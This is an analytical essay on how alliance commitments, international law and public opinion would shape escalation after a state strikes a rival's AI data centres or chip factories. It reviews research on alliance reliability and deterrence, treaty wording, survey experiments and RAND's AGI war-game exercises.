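The United States has signed defence pacts with more than 60 countries, which account for about a quarter of the world's people and nearly three-quarters of its economic output. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) asked whether these pacts had drawn the country into wars it would otherwise have avoided. He examined all 188 militarised disputes involving the United States between 1948 and 2010, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

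Beckley found some evidence of entanglement in 18 disputes, just under 10% of the total. These were part of five larger conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He thinks even these are doubtful, because the United States had other reasons to act, limited its help, or both. He also found at least four cases in which alliances kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the United States restrained an ally or went back on a commitment.

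South Korea likewise urged restraint on its ally in 1994, when it opposed bombing the North. A stronger partner can also restrain a weaker one. According to disputed reports, this is why Netanyahu held off new attacks on Iran.

Governments also word their promises carefully, and few alliances require automatic help in every circumstance. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, gives the example of SEATO, a Cold War pact for South-East Asia that required the United States to act only against communist aggression. The pact therefore did not oblige it to defend Pakistan, a fellow member, when India attacked in 1971. The United States had also made a commitment to Pakistan in a separate agreement, but its forces did not join the war.

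Beckley blames American overreach mostly on "self-entrapment", American leaders' habit of defining national interests too broadly and exaggerating threats. During the Vietnam War, for example, American officials said the United States had to fight to keep the trust of Japan and NATO, even though the NATO allies wanted it to stay out.

Lind replies that this is entanglement, because American leaders went to war partly out of worry about their alliances, even if they had misunderstood what their allies wanted. She also objects that Beckley closely examined only the 18 suspicious disputes, but not the other 170, which include the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis. If those also count as entanglement, then the list of cases includes the worst American wars of the Cold War and the crises that came closest to nuclear war.

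The sample is also biased in the other direction. Beckley counted only American disputes, so he left out wars that an American ally fought while the United States stayed out. Those wars would be some of the best evidence for his argument.

Beckley makes a good case that treaties rarely force the United States to fight. But five episodes of entanglement in about 65 years is one every 13 years, which is not very reassuring when a single episode can be as bad as Vietnam. Lind adds that entanglement should have been unusually unlikely during the Cold War because there were only two superpowers, so the risk could be higher in a world with more great powers.

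### How often states keep their promises

Published estimates of how often allies help in a war range from less than a quarter of cases to about three-quarters, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

Two studies from the 1980s found that states joined their allies' wars in 27% and 23% of cases. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that a state that stays out of an ally's war may still have kept its promise, because some allies promise only to consult each other or stay neutral, and others promise help only against a particular enemy. They compared each state's behaviour with its specific obligations in wars between 1816 and 1944, and found that alliances were reliable 74.5% of the time.

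Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018) used the same approach but extended the data to 2003. The overall fulfilment rate fell to 50%, and the rate for defence pacts was 41%. States kept 66% of their promises before 1945 but only 22% afterwards.

On that evidence, an attacker might expect to get away with a strike on almost anyone's ally. But Storm thinks the method behind the later figures is flawed because, she says, they imply that the United States has not kept a single alliance commitment since 1945, although most of its alliances have lasted.

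One reason is that the method counts an ally as reliable only if it goes to war. In 1958 China shelled islands held by the government in Taiwan, which had a defence treaty with the United States. The American navy escorted supply ships to the islands, and China never invaded them. The United States did not go to war, so its help did not count, even though that help may have been what Taiwan needed.

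The method also leaves out alliances that deter attacks, because it counts only those tested by war. Suppose there are 100 defence pacts, and the ally would fight in 80 of them. Attackers can't be sure which 80, but they can guess reasonably well. They attack five of the 80 countries with reliable allies and ten of the 20 with unreliable ones. Allies then help in five of the 15 wars, or 33%, although 80% would have kept their promises. Wars between states have also been fairly rare since 1945, so the figure for that period rests on a small sample.

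None of these percentages is therefore a good estimate of what Japan or a NATO country would do after a strike on American data centres. It is more useful to know when states break their promises. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), by Leeds, found that states were more likely to break them when their power or political institutions had changed since they signed. If AI shifts power as much as its supporters expect, it could make old promises less dependable just as states come to rely on them. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019) adds that an unreliable ally can leave a state worse off than no ally, because the state may have spent less on its own forces.

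### Whether alliances deter attacks

Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, studied which states started militarised disputes between 1816 and 1944. She found that the effect of an alliance depended on what the allies had promised. A state was less likely to start a dispute if its target had allies bound to defend it. It was more likely to start one if its own allies had promised to support an attack, or if outside powers had promised to stay neutral. If the pattern still holds, a Russian promise of neutrality could make a Chinese strike on the United States more likely, even if Russia stayed out of the fighting.

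Some defenders also deter better than others. Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a later study that Leeds co-wrote. It found that allies' strength and foreign policy positions both affected deterrence, and that alliances with more peacetime military coordination deterred challengers more successfully. This is encouraging for countries such as Japan and South Korea, whose forces train regularly with American ones.

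In 2015, Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers compared states before and after they formed defensive alliances, and argued that new alliances generally failed to deter conflict and could provoke it. Leeds and Jesse Johnson defended the view that alliances deter conflict.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. States often look for allies when they expect trouble, so comparing states before and after an alliance can make the alliance look harmful when the threat was already growing. Comparing states that have allies with states that don't is also difficult, because the two groups may differ in many other ways.

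Morrow's *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* (2017) tries to reconcile the two sides of this debate. He used a formal model to work out when an alliance should provoke and when it should deter, and concluded that both sides had included cases that did not belong in the comparison. When he reanalysed their data, he found suggestive evidence that alliances provoke only when the adversaries have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they do.

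American alliances in Asia are decades old, and China has had many disputes with the United States and its allies. On Morrow's account, these alliances should discourage a strike. A new guarantee to a country that has had no disputes with China, perhaps in return for hosting American data centres, would be more likely to provoke conflict.

These studies mostly concern who starts a dispute. An alliance that prevents most attacks can still make the remaining wars larger, so the findings on deterrence are compatible with what happened in 1914. The studies also cover disputes of every kind, and none of the researchers looked specifically at attacks on a single valuable facility.

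### A limited strike on a state with an ally

In the earlier two-period example, a successful strike on a rival's AI programme let the attacker demand 0.5 more later. If the strike has only a 40% chance of success, its expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This is more than the 0.1 the attacker loses by striking, so it goes ahead if the target has no allies.

Suppose instead that the target has an ally with a 0.3 probability of entering the war, which would add 1 to the attacker's losses. The expected loss from the strike rises to 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, twice the expected gain, so the attacker does not strike and the ally does not have to fight.

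But the attacker has to guess whether the ally will join the war. If it puts the probability at only 0.05, it expects a loss of 0.15 and strikes. The true probability is still 0.3, so the strike carries a 30% chance of a wider war. The attacker would have stayed at peace if it had estimated the probability correctly.

| Attacker's estimate that the ally will join | True chance | Expected cost of the strike | Result | Chance of a wider war |
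|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.10 | Strike | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.40 | No strike | 0% |
| 5% | 30% | 0.15 | Strike | 30% |
| 30% | 5% | 0.40 | No strike | 0% |

The last row is a successful bluff, in which the ally would probably have stayed out but the attacker didn't know it.

The expected loss equals the expected gain when the attacker's estimate is 10%, so in this example an attacker that judged the ally correctly would never accept more than a 10% chance of a wider war. The limit is higher if the strike is more likely to work. With an 80% chance of success, the expected gain is 0.4 and the limit rises to 30%.

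The attacker's own allies can also make it more willing to strike. Suppose that by sharing the fighting, they reduce its loss in a wider war from 1 to 0.3. In the original case, with a 40% chance of success and a 30% chance that the target's ally joins, the attacker's expected loss falls to 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.19. This is less than the expected gain of 0.2, so the attacker strikes even though it has misjudged nothing.

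Even an unreliable ally may deter a strike. If the attacker used Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's 41% for defence pacts as the chance that the ally would help, it would expect a loss of 0.51 and would not attack, even with an 80% chance of success. The result depends heavily on what kind of help the attacker expects. If the ally would send only weapons and intelligence, reducing the attacker's loss from that help from 1 to 0.2, the same 41% chance would bring the expected loss from the strike to about 0.18. The attacker would then go ahead with a 40% chance of success.

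An attacker could easily misjudge whether its rival's allies would fight. In 1914 German leaders hoped that Britain would stay out, and the British government itself did not decide until the last days of the crisis. A government considering a strike on AI would have even less evidence to judge from, because no ally has ever had to decide whether to go to war over a destroyed data centre.

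## Which commitments a strike on AI infrastructure would trigger

An ally deciding whether to fight over a strike on a data centre would start with what it had promised. Most of these promises are short and decades old, and none mentions data centres. Their wording often determines whether a strike would count as an attack on an ally, but it usually leaves the response up to the state that made the promise.

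### What the documents promise

Under Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty*, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on them all. Each member must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", so one country could send an army and another medical supplies. The allies have invoked Article 5 once, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. They began by sending radar planes to patrol American skies and warships to the eastern Mediterranean.

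In the American treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, each party declares that it would act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitution. The treaties differ mainly in geography. The treaty with Japan, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960), covers only territory that Japan administers. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Austin Says U.S. Committed to Defending Japan, Including Senkaku Islands*, the United States considers this to include the Senkaku Islands, which China claims. Christian Herter, the secretary of state in 1960, explained that Japan read its constitution as allowing only self-defence. The United States would therefore have to act if China bombed a data centre in Osaka, but Japan would owe nothing under the treaty if the target were in Texas.

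The Philippines' *Mutual Defense Treaty* with the United States (United Nations Treaty Series, 1953) also covers each party's armed forces, public vessels and aircraft in the Pacific. An attack on an American warship off Guam would count, but an attack on a company's cable ship probably would not. The treaty covers each country's "metropolitan territory" too. Australia's treaty with the United States has the same wording, and Australia invoked that treaty after the 11 September attacks, so the Philippines might have to respond to a strike on Texas.

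The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980 and has relied since then on the Taiwan Relations Act (*Taiwan Relations*, 2024). Under the act, the United States supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons and keeps the capacity to resist force against it, but does not promise to use that capacity. If Taiwan is in danger, the president and Congress decide on "appropriate action". In 2021 Congress added a policy of being able to resist a "fait accompli", which it defined as China invading and seizing Taiwan before the United States can respond effectively. A missile strike that wrecked Taiwan's chip factories but left its government in place would not fit that definition.

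North Korea's treaties have the strongest wording. The *Treaty of Friendship, Co-operation and Mutual Assistance* (1961), published by The World and Japan Database, commits China and North Korea each to give immediate military help "by all means at its disposal" if an armed attack puts the other in a state of war. The treaty has no geographical limit. It also has no end date, so the 2021 "renewal" that Hiru News (2026) reports was not legally necessary. Russia made almost the same promise to North Korea in a 2024 treaty, whose text NK News reported. That treaty took effect in December 2024, according to Interfax's *Russia-N. Korea Treaty of Comprehensive Strategic Partnership takes effect* (2024).

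These promises are less automatic than they look. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says China has always kept as much freedom as it could in interpreting its treaty with North Korea. When Xi Jinping and Kim Jong Un exchanged messages for the treaty's 65th anniversary in July 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *Xi Jinping Exchanges Messages of Congratulations with General Secretary of the WPK* (2026), repeatedly praised their friendship but did not repeat the promise to fight. Sun's colleague Rachel Minyoung Lee notes that nobody invoked the similar Soviet–North Korean promise between 1961 and 1996.

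The 1961 treaty between China and North Korea commits each country to defend the other. If the United States bombed Chinese data centres and China considered itself at war, the treaty would require North Korea to help China.

In September 2025, Saudi Arabia and nuclear-armed Pakistan agreed that "any aggression against either country shall be considered an aggression against both", according to their joint statement, carried by the Pakistani news agency APP. The governments have not published the full agreement. The Belfer Center compares this clause with NATO's Article 5 but says it does not give Saudi Arabia a nuclear umbrella. Puri (2025), in *Saudi Arabia and Pakistan’s mutual defence pact sets a precedent*, doubted that anyone could yet tell how robust the pact would be in practice. When Iran attacked Saudi Arabia in 2026, Pakistan became one of the main mediators.

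President Trump gave Qatar a similar assurance in a 2025 executive order, after Israel bombed Doha. The order treats an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or "critical infrastructure" as a threat to the United States. A large data centre could plausibly count as critical infrastructure. But the Senate never voted on the order, and any president can revoke it.

| Commitment | What sets it off | Where | What the other party owes |
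|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | Armed attack | Europe, North America, Turkey, North Atlantic islands; forces there and in the Mediterranean | Whatever action each member "deems necessary" |
| US–Philippines, 1951 | Armed attack | Metropolitan territory, Pacific islands; forces, public vessels and aircraft in the Pacific | Action to meet the danger, under its constitution |
| US–South Korea, 1953 | Armed attack | Territory either party lawfully controls in the Pacific area | The same |
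| US–Japan, 1960 | Armed attack | Territory Japan administers | The same |
| Taiwan Relations Act, 1979 | Any threat to Taiwan's security, society or economy | Taiwan | Arms; otherwise "appropriate action" |
| China–North Korea, 1961 | Armed attack leading to a state of war | No limit | Immediate military help by all available means |
| Russia–North Korea, 2024 | Armed aggression leading to a state of war | No limit | The same, in line with the UN Charter |
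| Saudi Arabia–Pakistan, 2025 | "Any aggression" | No published limit | Not published |
| US order on Qatar, 2025 | Armed attack | Qatar, including critical infrastructure | Lawful and appropriate measures, military if necessary |

### When a state may strike first

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The United States made the same commitment in Article 1 of its treaty with Japan, and similar ones in its treaty with the Philippines and the North Atlantic Treaty. The Charter allows force when the Security Council authorises it, but China, Russia and the United States can each veto a resolution. A state planning to attack American or Chinese AI would therefore have to rely on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

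Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait to be attacked before it uses force in self-defence. Some read Article 51 literally and say it must. Others think an older right to forestall an imminent attack survived the Charter. They cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, told Britain that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

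The Bush administration claimed a much wider right in 2002, arguing that the United States could act even when it did not know when or where an enemy would attack. Few governments agreed. Two years later, a panel of experts advising the UN secretary-general accepted force against imminent attacks, but concluded that a state facing a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council.

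A government that wanted to bomb a rival's AI project would probably argue that this was its last chance to act, because nobody could defend against a finished superintelligence. Some lawyers consider a closing window of opportunity when judging whether an attack is imminent, but the government would still have to show that its rival intended to attack. In Fearon's model, states fight preventive wars because they fear decades of worse bargains, and international law gives no right to use force to avoid them. A preventive strike on an AI programme would therefore be unlawful on almost every reading of the law, even if the attacker's forecasts were correct.

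If a strike were illegal, that would matter to allies whose help the attacker needed. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, a state that lets another use its territory for an act of aggression commits aggression too. Japan would therefore have a legal reason to refuse the use of its bases, in addition to the risk of Chinese missile attacks.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

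Once a war has begun, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, whichever side started it. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military target only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. China has joined this agreement, but the United States and Iran have not. The United States accepts a similar definition but extends it to industries that sustain a war, such as oil exports. Many other governments reject that extension.

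A data centre that runs intelligence software for an army would probably meet both conditions. In the usual view, the fact that banks and hospitals also use it does not make it immune from attack. The attacker must still take precautions and call off the strike if it expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Lawyers disagree about how much indirect harm to count, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its records. The attacker must also do what it can to check what the building is used for. If RUSI is right that Iran did not know whether the Amazon sites were used for military work, Iran would find those strikes hard to justify.

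A data centre that is only training a commercial model is a civilian object. Intended military use can make it a lawful target, but the attacker would need evidence of that intention. The possibility that an army might one day want the model is not enough. Strategists worry most about strikes on data centres training models that rivals fear, but these strikes are harder to justify legally than strikes on a data centre that handles an army's routine logistics, unless the attacker can connect the model to military plans.

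### A missile strike on an ally, or on a country with no treaty

If China fired missiles at an American company's data centre in Japan or Norway, the attack would fall within the American treaty with Japan or the North Atlantic Treaty, because both cover territory regardless of who owns the buildings on it. A government that wanted to avoid responding would find it hard to argue that a single missile was too small to count if it had destroyed a data centre worth billions. The International Court of Justice has distinguished armed attacks from mere border incidents, but it has also accepted that the mining of one warship might be enough to justify self-defence. The allies would therefore argue mainly about how to respond, which the treaties leave to them.

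The United States would have more reason than China to bomb ByteDance's cluster in Norway. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty makes no exception for attacks by a fellow member, so Norway could in theory ask its allies for help against the United States, though the United States would surely ask Norway to switch the cluster off before attacking it.

If China instead hit an American-owned data centre in Malaysia, no American defence treaty would apply. Ownership would probably not give the United States a right of self-defence either. In 2003 the International Court of Justice held that an attack on the *Texaco Caribbean*, a tanker owned by an American company but not flying the American flag, was not in itself an attack on the United States. Malaysia would be the victim, and under the court's earlier rulings other states could use force on its behalf only if it declared that it had been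 attacked and asked for help. Britain, Australia and New Zealand have agreed to consult Malaysia and Singapore if either is attacked, but they have not promised to fight.

Malaysia's government would therefore have much control over whether the conflict could lawfully spread. It might prefer compensation to fighting on its territory. An American president could still send forces to the region, or retaliate and argue about the law later.

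Brookings also warns that the United States might take on further defence commitments if training clusters that are slow to replace became concentrated abroad. If those commitments mentioned critical infrastructure, as the US promise to Qatar does, it would be harder to argue that a strike on a data centre was only a company's problem.

### A cyberattack that destroys equipment

A cyberattack might ruin thousands of chips in a Japanese data centre by shutting down its cooling. None of the treaties defines an armed attack, so governments have tried to clarify through declarations whether a cyberattack could count as one. NATO's leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, and that they would decide case by case. The United States and Japan announced in 2019 that a cyberattack could fall under their treaty in some circumstances.

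Physical damage strengthens the case that a strike is an armed attack, but lawyers disagree about how much damage is enough. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, treats the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges as a use of force but records disagreement among its experts about whether it was also an armed attack. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, so it might claim a right to retaliate over damage that some of its allies consider too minor to count as an armed attack.

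The allies would also need to agree on who was responsible. In 2022 Albania, a NATO member, blamed Iran for a cyberattack that disrupted government services. Its government considered invoking Article 5 but settled for breaking off diplomatic relations. That attack apparently destroyed no physical equipment, so the destruction of a data centre would put more pressure on the alliance. Still, a victim that wanted to avoid a war could blame the damage on an equipment failure and not ask its allies for help.

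For Taiwan, Congress has prepared a milder response. Under a 2024 law, American officials consult European governments on sanctions to impose if China blockades Taiwan, seizes its outlying islands or threatens its infrastructure with a cyberattack.

### An ally that strikes first

Suppose the United States bombs data centres in China, and China fires back at an American base in Okinawa and a data centre in Texas. Both targets are in territory the treaties cover, and neither treaty makes an exception for a member that started the fighting. But both treaties rest on the right of self-defence, and a state has no right to defend itself against another's lawful self-defence. If China's strikes were lawful self-defence, the allies would have no legal basis for joining the war against it.

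In practice, each ally would judge this for itself. A government that wanted to stay out could argue that the United States had bombed first. NATO as an alliance stayed out of the Iran war of 2026. A government that wanted to help could reply that missiles aimed at Texas were revenge, because self-defence must be necessary and proportionate.

When the US Senate approved the treaty with South Korea, it worried that South Korea might start a war, because its president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to reunify Korea by force. The Senate recorded its understanding that neither side had to help the other except against an external armed attack. Similarly, the Wilson Center points out that China must help North Korea only if North Korea is attacked.

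Such limits work only if governments choose to observe them. Help under the Russia–North Korea treaty must be consistent with Article 51 of the UN Charter, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea, Russia Strengthen Military Ties*. Russia signed the treaty two years after invading Ukraine. When Ukrainian forces entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024, North Korea sent troops to fight them and later cited the treaty's mutual defence clause as the reason.

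### A path to general war through Taiwan

A strike on Taiwan could trigger more of these commitments than a strike almost anywhere else. The sequence below is possible rather than likely, and at least one government could stop it at each step.

One scenario begins when Chinese leaders believe that an American company is a few years from superintelligence and order missile strikes on the Taiwanese factories that make its chips. They could decide against this because China depends on those factories too.

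The Taiwan Relations Act would then require the American president to inform Congress and decide with it on appropriate action. Sanctions and more weapons for Taiwan would satisfy the Act. To reassure other allies, the president might instead send ships and aircraft to defend the island, perhaps before Congress had voted.

To fight effectively near Taiwan, American forces would want to fly from Japan. An attack on Taiwan is not an attack on Japanese territory, so notes exchanged in 1960 require the United States to consult Japan before launching combat operations from its bases there. President Eisenhower also assured Japan's prime minister that the United States did not intend to act against Japan's wishes. Tokyo could therefore refuse, which would force American aircraft to operate from carriers and more distant islands. But it might well agree. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi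 told parliament that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, the condition under which Japanese law lets its forces fight alongside an ally.

If Japan agreed, China would have to choose between leaving the bases alone and attacking them while many of the aircraft were still on the ground. An attack would trigger the American treaty with Japan and give Japan its own right of self-defence. Holding back might keep Japanese forces out of the war, but Chinese commanders would have to accept repeated attacks from airfields they could reach. If China also sank an American warship, the Philippines would have to decide how to respond under its treaty with the United States.

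The United States might next want to destroy missile launchers on the Chinese mainland. It could limit itself to defending Taiwan and the bases, but China could then keep firing. Attacking the mainland would give China grounds to ask North Korea for help. Beijing might not ask, because Sun explains that China wants to avoid getting tied to North Korea and Russia. But Kim could also decide on his own to take advantage of American forces being busy elsewhere and attack South Korea.

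A North Korean attack would trigger the American treaty with South Korea. If American and South Korean forces then struck North Korea, North Korea could ask for the help Russia promised in 2024. Russia could refuse by arguing that North Korea had started the fighting. Russia and China have promised only to consult each other if one of them is threatened, so of Russia's treaties with China and North Korea, only the one with North Korea could require Russia to fight.

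The European allies might still have no obligation at this stage. Guam and Hawaii lie outside the area that the North Atlantic Treaty covers, so China could hit American bases on both without triggering Article 5. An attack on the American mainland, such as a strike on a data centre in Texas, would trigger it. Every other NATO member would then have to choose its own response, and some might send only intelligence or air defences.

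Nuclear weapons could enter the war before any of these treaties had drawn in Russia or Europe. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so American attacks on conventional launchers might destroy nuclear ones as well. Washington could leave the launchers alone and accept the damage they did. If it attacked them, Chinese leaders would have to decide whether the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear forces.

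Only a few of these decisions would have to go badly to produce a war among the United States, China and Japan. Suppose China has already hit the factories. If there were a 50% chance that the United States would fight, a 50% chance that Japan would then open its bases, and a 50% chance that China would then attack them, the probability of all three would be 12.5%. If each chance were 80%, it would be 51%. The higher figures may be more realistic once American forces are fighting, because a government will find it harder to stop when its pilots are dying than before it has sent them.

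## What survey experiments and crisis exercises show

Nobody knows how likely the United States would be to fight over Taiwan's chip factories, or Japan to open its bases afterwards. No government has faced these decisions, so researchers describe an imaginary crisis and see how people respond.

In a survey experiment, researchers give everyone nearly the same story and change one detail at random. Suppose they tell 1,000 people that one country has invaded another, and tell a random half of them that the victim is an ally. If 60% of that half want to send troops and only 40% of the others do, the alliance raised support by 20 percentage points, give or take about six, because the two randomly chosen halves should otherwise be much alike. People may be more willing to send troops in a questionnaire than in a real war, but that should affect both halves about equally, so the 20-point difference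 is more trustworthy than the 60%.

In a crisis exercise, a small group of experienced people play a government for a few hours or days. They argue, ask for information and have to recommend a course of action before time runs out. This is closer to how governments decide than answering a survey is, and the organisers can hear the players' reasons. But organisers who run a game only a few times can't easily change one detail and hold everything else constant, so it is hard to tell what caused a decision.

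### Public support for a preventive strike

To study why democracies rarely fight each other, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks put an experiment into opinion polls in the United States and Britain (*Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, 2013). Respondents read about an unnamed country that had refused to stop its nuclear weapons program and would have its first bomb within six months. Some were told that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. They then said whether they would support an attack on its nuclear sites.

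About 53% of the Americans supported attacking the autocracy, and 42% supported attacking the democracy. In Britain, the figures were about 34% and 21%. Respondents saw the democracy as less threatening and attacking it as less moral, but they did not think such an attack would be much more costly or more likely to fail.

The scenario, a counterproliferation strike, is one of the closest matches in this research to an attack on a rival's AI. The result suggests that an American president could more easily win support for a strike on China than for one on an equally threatening democracy. It fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that governments mostly attack, or consider attacking, the nuclear programmes of authoritarian states. Some critics argue that racial prejudice explains the apparent effect of democracy, but even if they are right, an attack on China would hardly be less popular.

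In a similar experiment, by contrast, Chinese respondents did not seem to distinguish between democracies and other countries once the researchers accounted for whether the United Nations approved of the war, which had a larger effect. The United States could veto UN approval of a Chinese strike on American data centres, though public disapproval may matter less to Chinese leaders because they do not need to win elections.

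Opinion on the war with Iran provides a rough check on the American answers. In YouGov's *Alliances Experiment* (2026), a poll of 1,106 American citizens in late March, 32% called American military action in Iran justified and 45% called it unjustified. Iran is an autocracy, like the imaginary target, but support was about 20 points lower than for the imaginary strike.

The two questions differ, since Iran was not known to be six months from a bomb and the war had gone far beyond its nuclear sites by late March. Many respondents will also have answered according to what they thought of Trump. But a strike on Chinese AI would have similar problems, since its supporters could not prove how close the danger was and people's opinions of the president would affect whether they supported it. The 32% may therefore be a better guide than the 53% to how Americans would see such a strike a month later.

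### What people have been asked about AI

No large representative survey seems to have asked whether people would support an attack on another country's AI facilities. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, but asked about support for using AI in the armed forces. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports a Gallup finding that 87% of Americans think foreign governments are at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within two decades. People who expect such an attack might want to strike first, or they might prefer better defences or a treaty.

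*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, asked participants to imagine a crisis in which their national security team saw a plausible existential threat and unanimously recommended an immediate military strike. Of those who read this scenario, 38% authorised the strike. Most did not, even though the advisers' unanimity pushed them strongly towards approval.

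The scenario may also have made diplomacy seem more likely. Participants who read it put the chance that the United States and China would jointly pause AI development within a hundred years at 19%, compared with 13% among those who had not read it. For mutual inspections, the estimates were 28% and 23%. If the scenario had no effect, differences this large would turn up about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence, and when another researcher tested a similar story on about 40 Americans, it had no significant effect on their attitudes to cooperation.

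### Public support for defending an ally

Tomz and Weeks (2021), in *Military Alliances and Public Support for War*, found that an alliance treaty greatly increased Americans' stated willingness to defend a country that had been attacked. Respondents worried that the United States would otherwise lose its reputation for keeping promises, and felt a moral duty to be fair and loyal to an ally.

The alliance increased support for intervention most when intervention would be costly, when the United States had little at stake and when the victim was not a democracy, though support was not necessarily highest in those cases. In a hypothetical example, a treaty might raise support for defending a democracy in an easy war from 60% to 80%, and support for defending an autocracy in a hard war from 25% to 60%. The treaty adds 35 points in the hard war and 20 in the easy one, but support is still lower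 in the hard war.

A strike on a single data centre could be a hard case of this kind. Most Americans would have little at stake in a damaged building in the Philippines, and a war with China would be extremely costly. Without a treaty, they might ignore the attack, but the existing treaty might make them feel obliged to respond. But people in these experiments usually read about an invasion or a similar act of aggression against a whole country, and they might not feel the same duty to respond to a missile that kills a few technicians.

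People outside the United States are also more likely to support military intervention when the victim is an ally. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes an experiment that Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondrej Rosendorf ran on representative samples in six countries. They used 16 versions of the story, varying whether the victim was an ally, whether it was a democracy, how much was at stake and how costly intervention would be. An alliance raised support most in Britain, then in the United States, Russia and China, and least in India and Brazil.

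Chinese respondents were also fairly willing to defend a country that was not an ally, so the smaller effect of an alliance in China doesn't mean that the Chinese public would be less willing than the American public to fight for a partner such as North Korea. Russian respondents were reluctant to defend any country, with or without a treaty. Their government sent soldiers to Ukraine anyway, so public reluctance may not restrain it much.

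*How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support* (Tomz, Weeks and Bansak, 2023) reports an experiment on 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries. Voters read that Russia had attacked Bosnia, Finland, Georgia or Sweden, and the researchers varied whether the victim belonged to NATO. In all 13 countries, voters were far more willing to use force if the victim was a member. Membership raised support more for defending Bosnia and Georgia than for defending Finland and Sweden, which many voters would have defended anyway.

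These results make allies look more dependable than the historical counts of broken promises do. But a country's voters may be willing to fight when its leaders are not, and leaders can change voters' minds. In two experiments, American adults became less willing to send troops when the president and the opposition both told them that a treaty did not legally require it. This legal argument reduced support more than saying that a war was not in the national interest. Because most of the treaties let each government decide how to respond, a president who wanted to stay out after a strike on a data centre could truthfully make the same argument.

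Leaders can also raise public support for using force by invoking a treaty. The University of Georgia's *Defense Treaties Affect Support of Military Action* describes surveys of two groups of more than 1,500 Americans about possible crises. In one scenario, where North and South Korea were close to war, people reminded of the American treaty with South Korea were more willing to use force and accepted more civilian and military deaths.

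Support also depends on the respondent's party and on how a pollster asks the question. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023) reports four experiments on defending South Korea, in which Republicans were consistently less supportive than Democrats. YouGov found that Americans were seven points more likely to say the United States should help its allies just after answering a question about allies helping the United States. So after a strike on Texas, American opinion about Japan might depend partly on whether Japan had offered to help.

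Earlier research found that Americans see cyber conflict as different from ordinary warfare, so they may be less willing to defend an ally after a cyberattack than after a physical attack. If so, a government that wanted to damage a data centre in Japan without starting a war would have another reason to use malware instead of missiles.

It is less clear how Americans would react if the United States attacked a facility in an allied country, such as ByteDance's cluster in Norway. *We Only Care What You Do, Not Who You Are* reports two experiments in which support for war against a state that abused human rights hardly changed when that state was an ally. Americans might similarly care more about what the computers in Norway were doing than about whose territory they were on. But the finding may not apply to this case, because Norway is a friendly democracy and hosting a Chinese company's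 servers is not a human rights abuse.

### Whether leaders take notice

Tomz, Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo presented hypothetical crises to members of Israel's parliament. They reported in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* that the politicians were more willing to use force when they believed the public favoured it.

The same seems to hold for nuclear weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and American and British government employees. They were significantly more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a non-nuclear country if they read that the public supported it. Public support also made other countries' nuclear threats seem more credible to them. If Chinese officials think the same way, an American promise to defend Japan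 will deter them better if polls show that Americans support it.

Foreign policy professionals also respond to the word "ally". *How Do Foreign Policy Experts Think About Allies?*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports an experiment on nearly 700 people in Congress, federal agencies, think tanks and universities. Respondents were more willing to support groups that the researchers described as allies. Expertise therefore does not prevent the kind of effect that Tomz and Weeks found in the public, though supporting a foreign group is a much smaller step than going to war with China.

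### RAND's exercises on AGI

RAND has run the largest known set of exercises on how an American government might react to AGI. In 2025 Rich Girven reported that his colleagues had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasted two hours, so the average session had about 13 players. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

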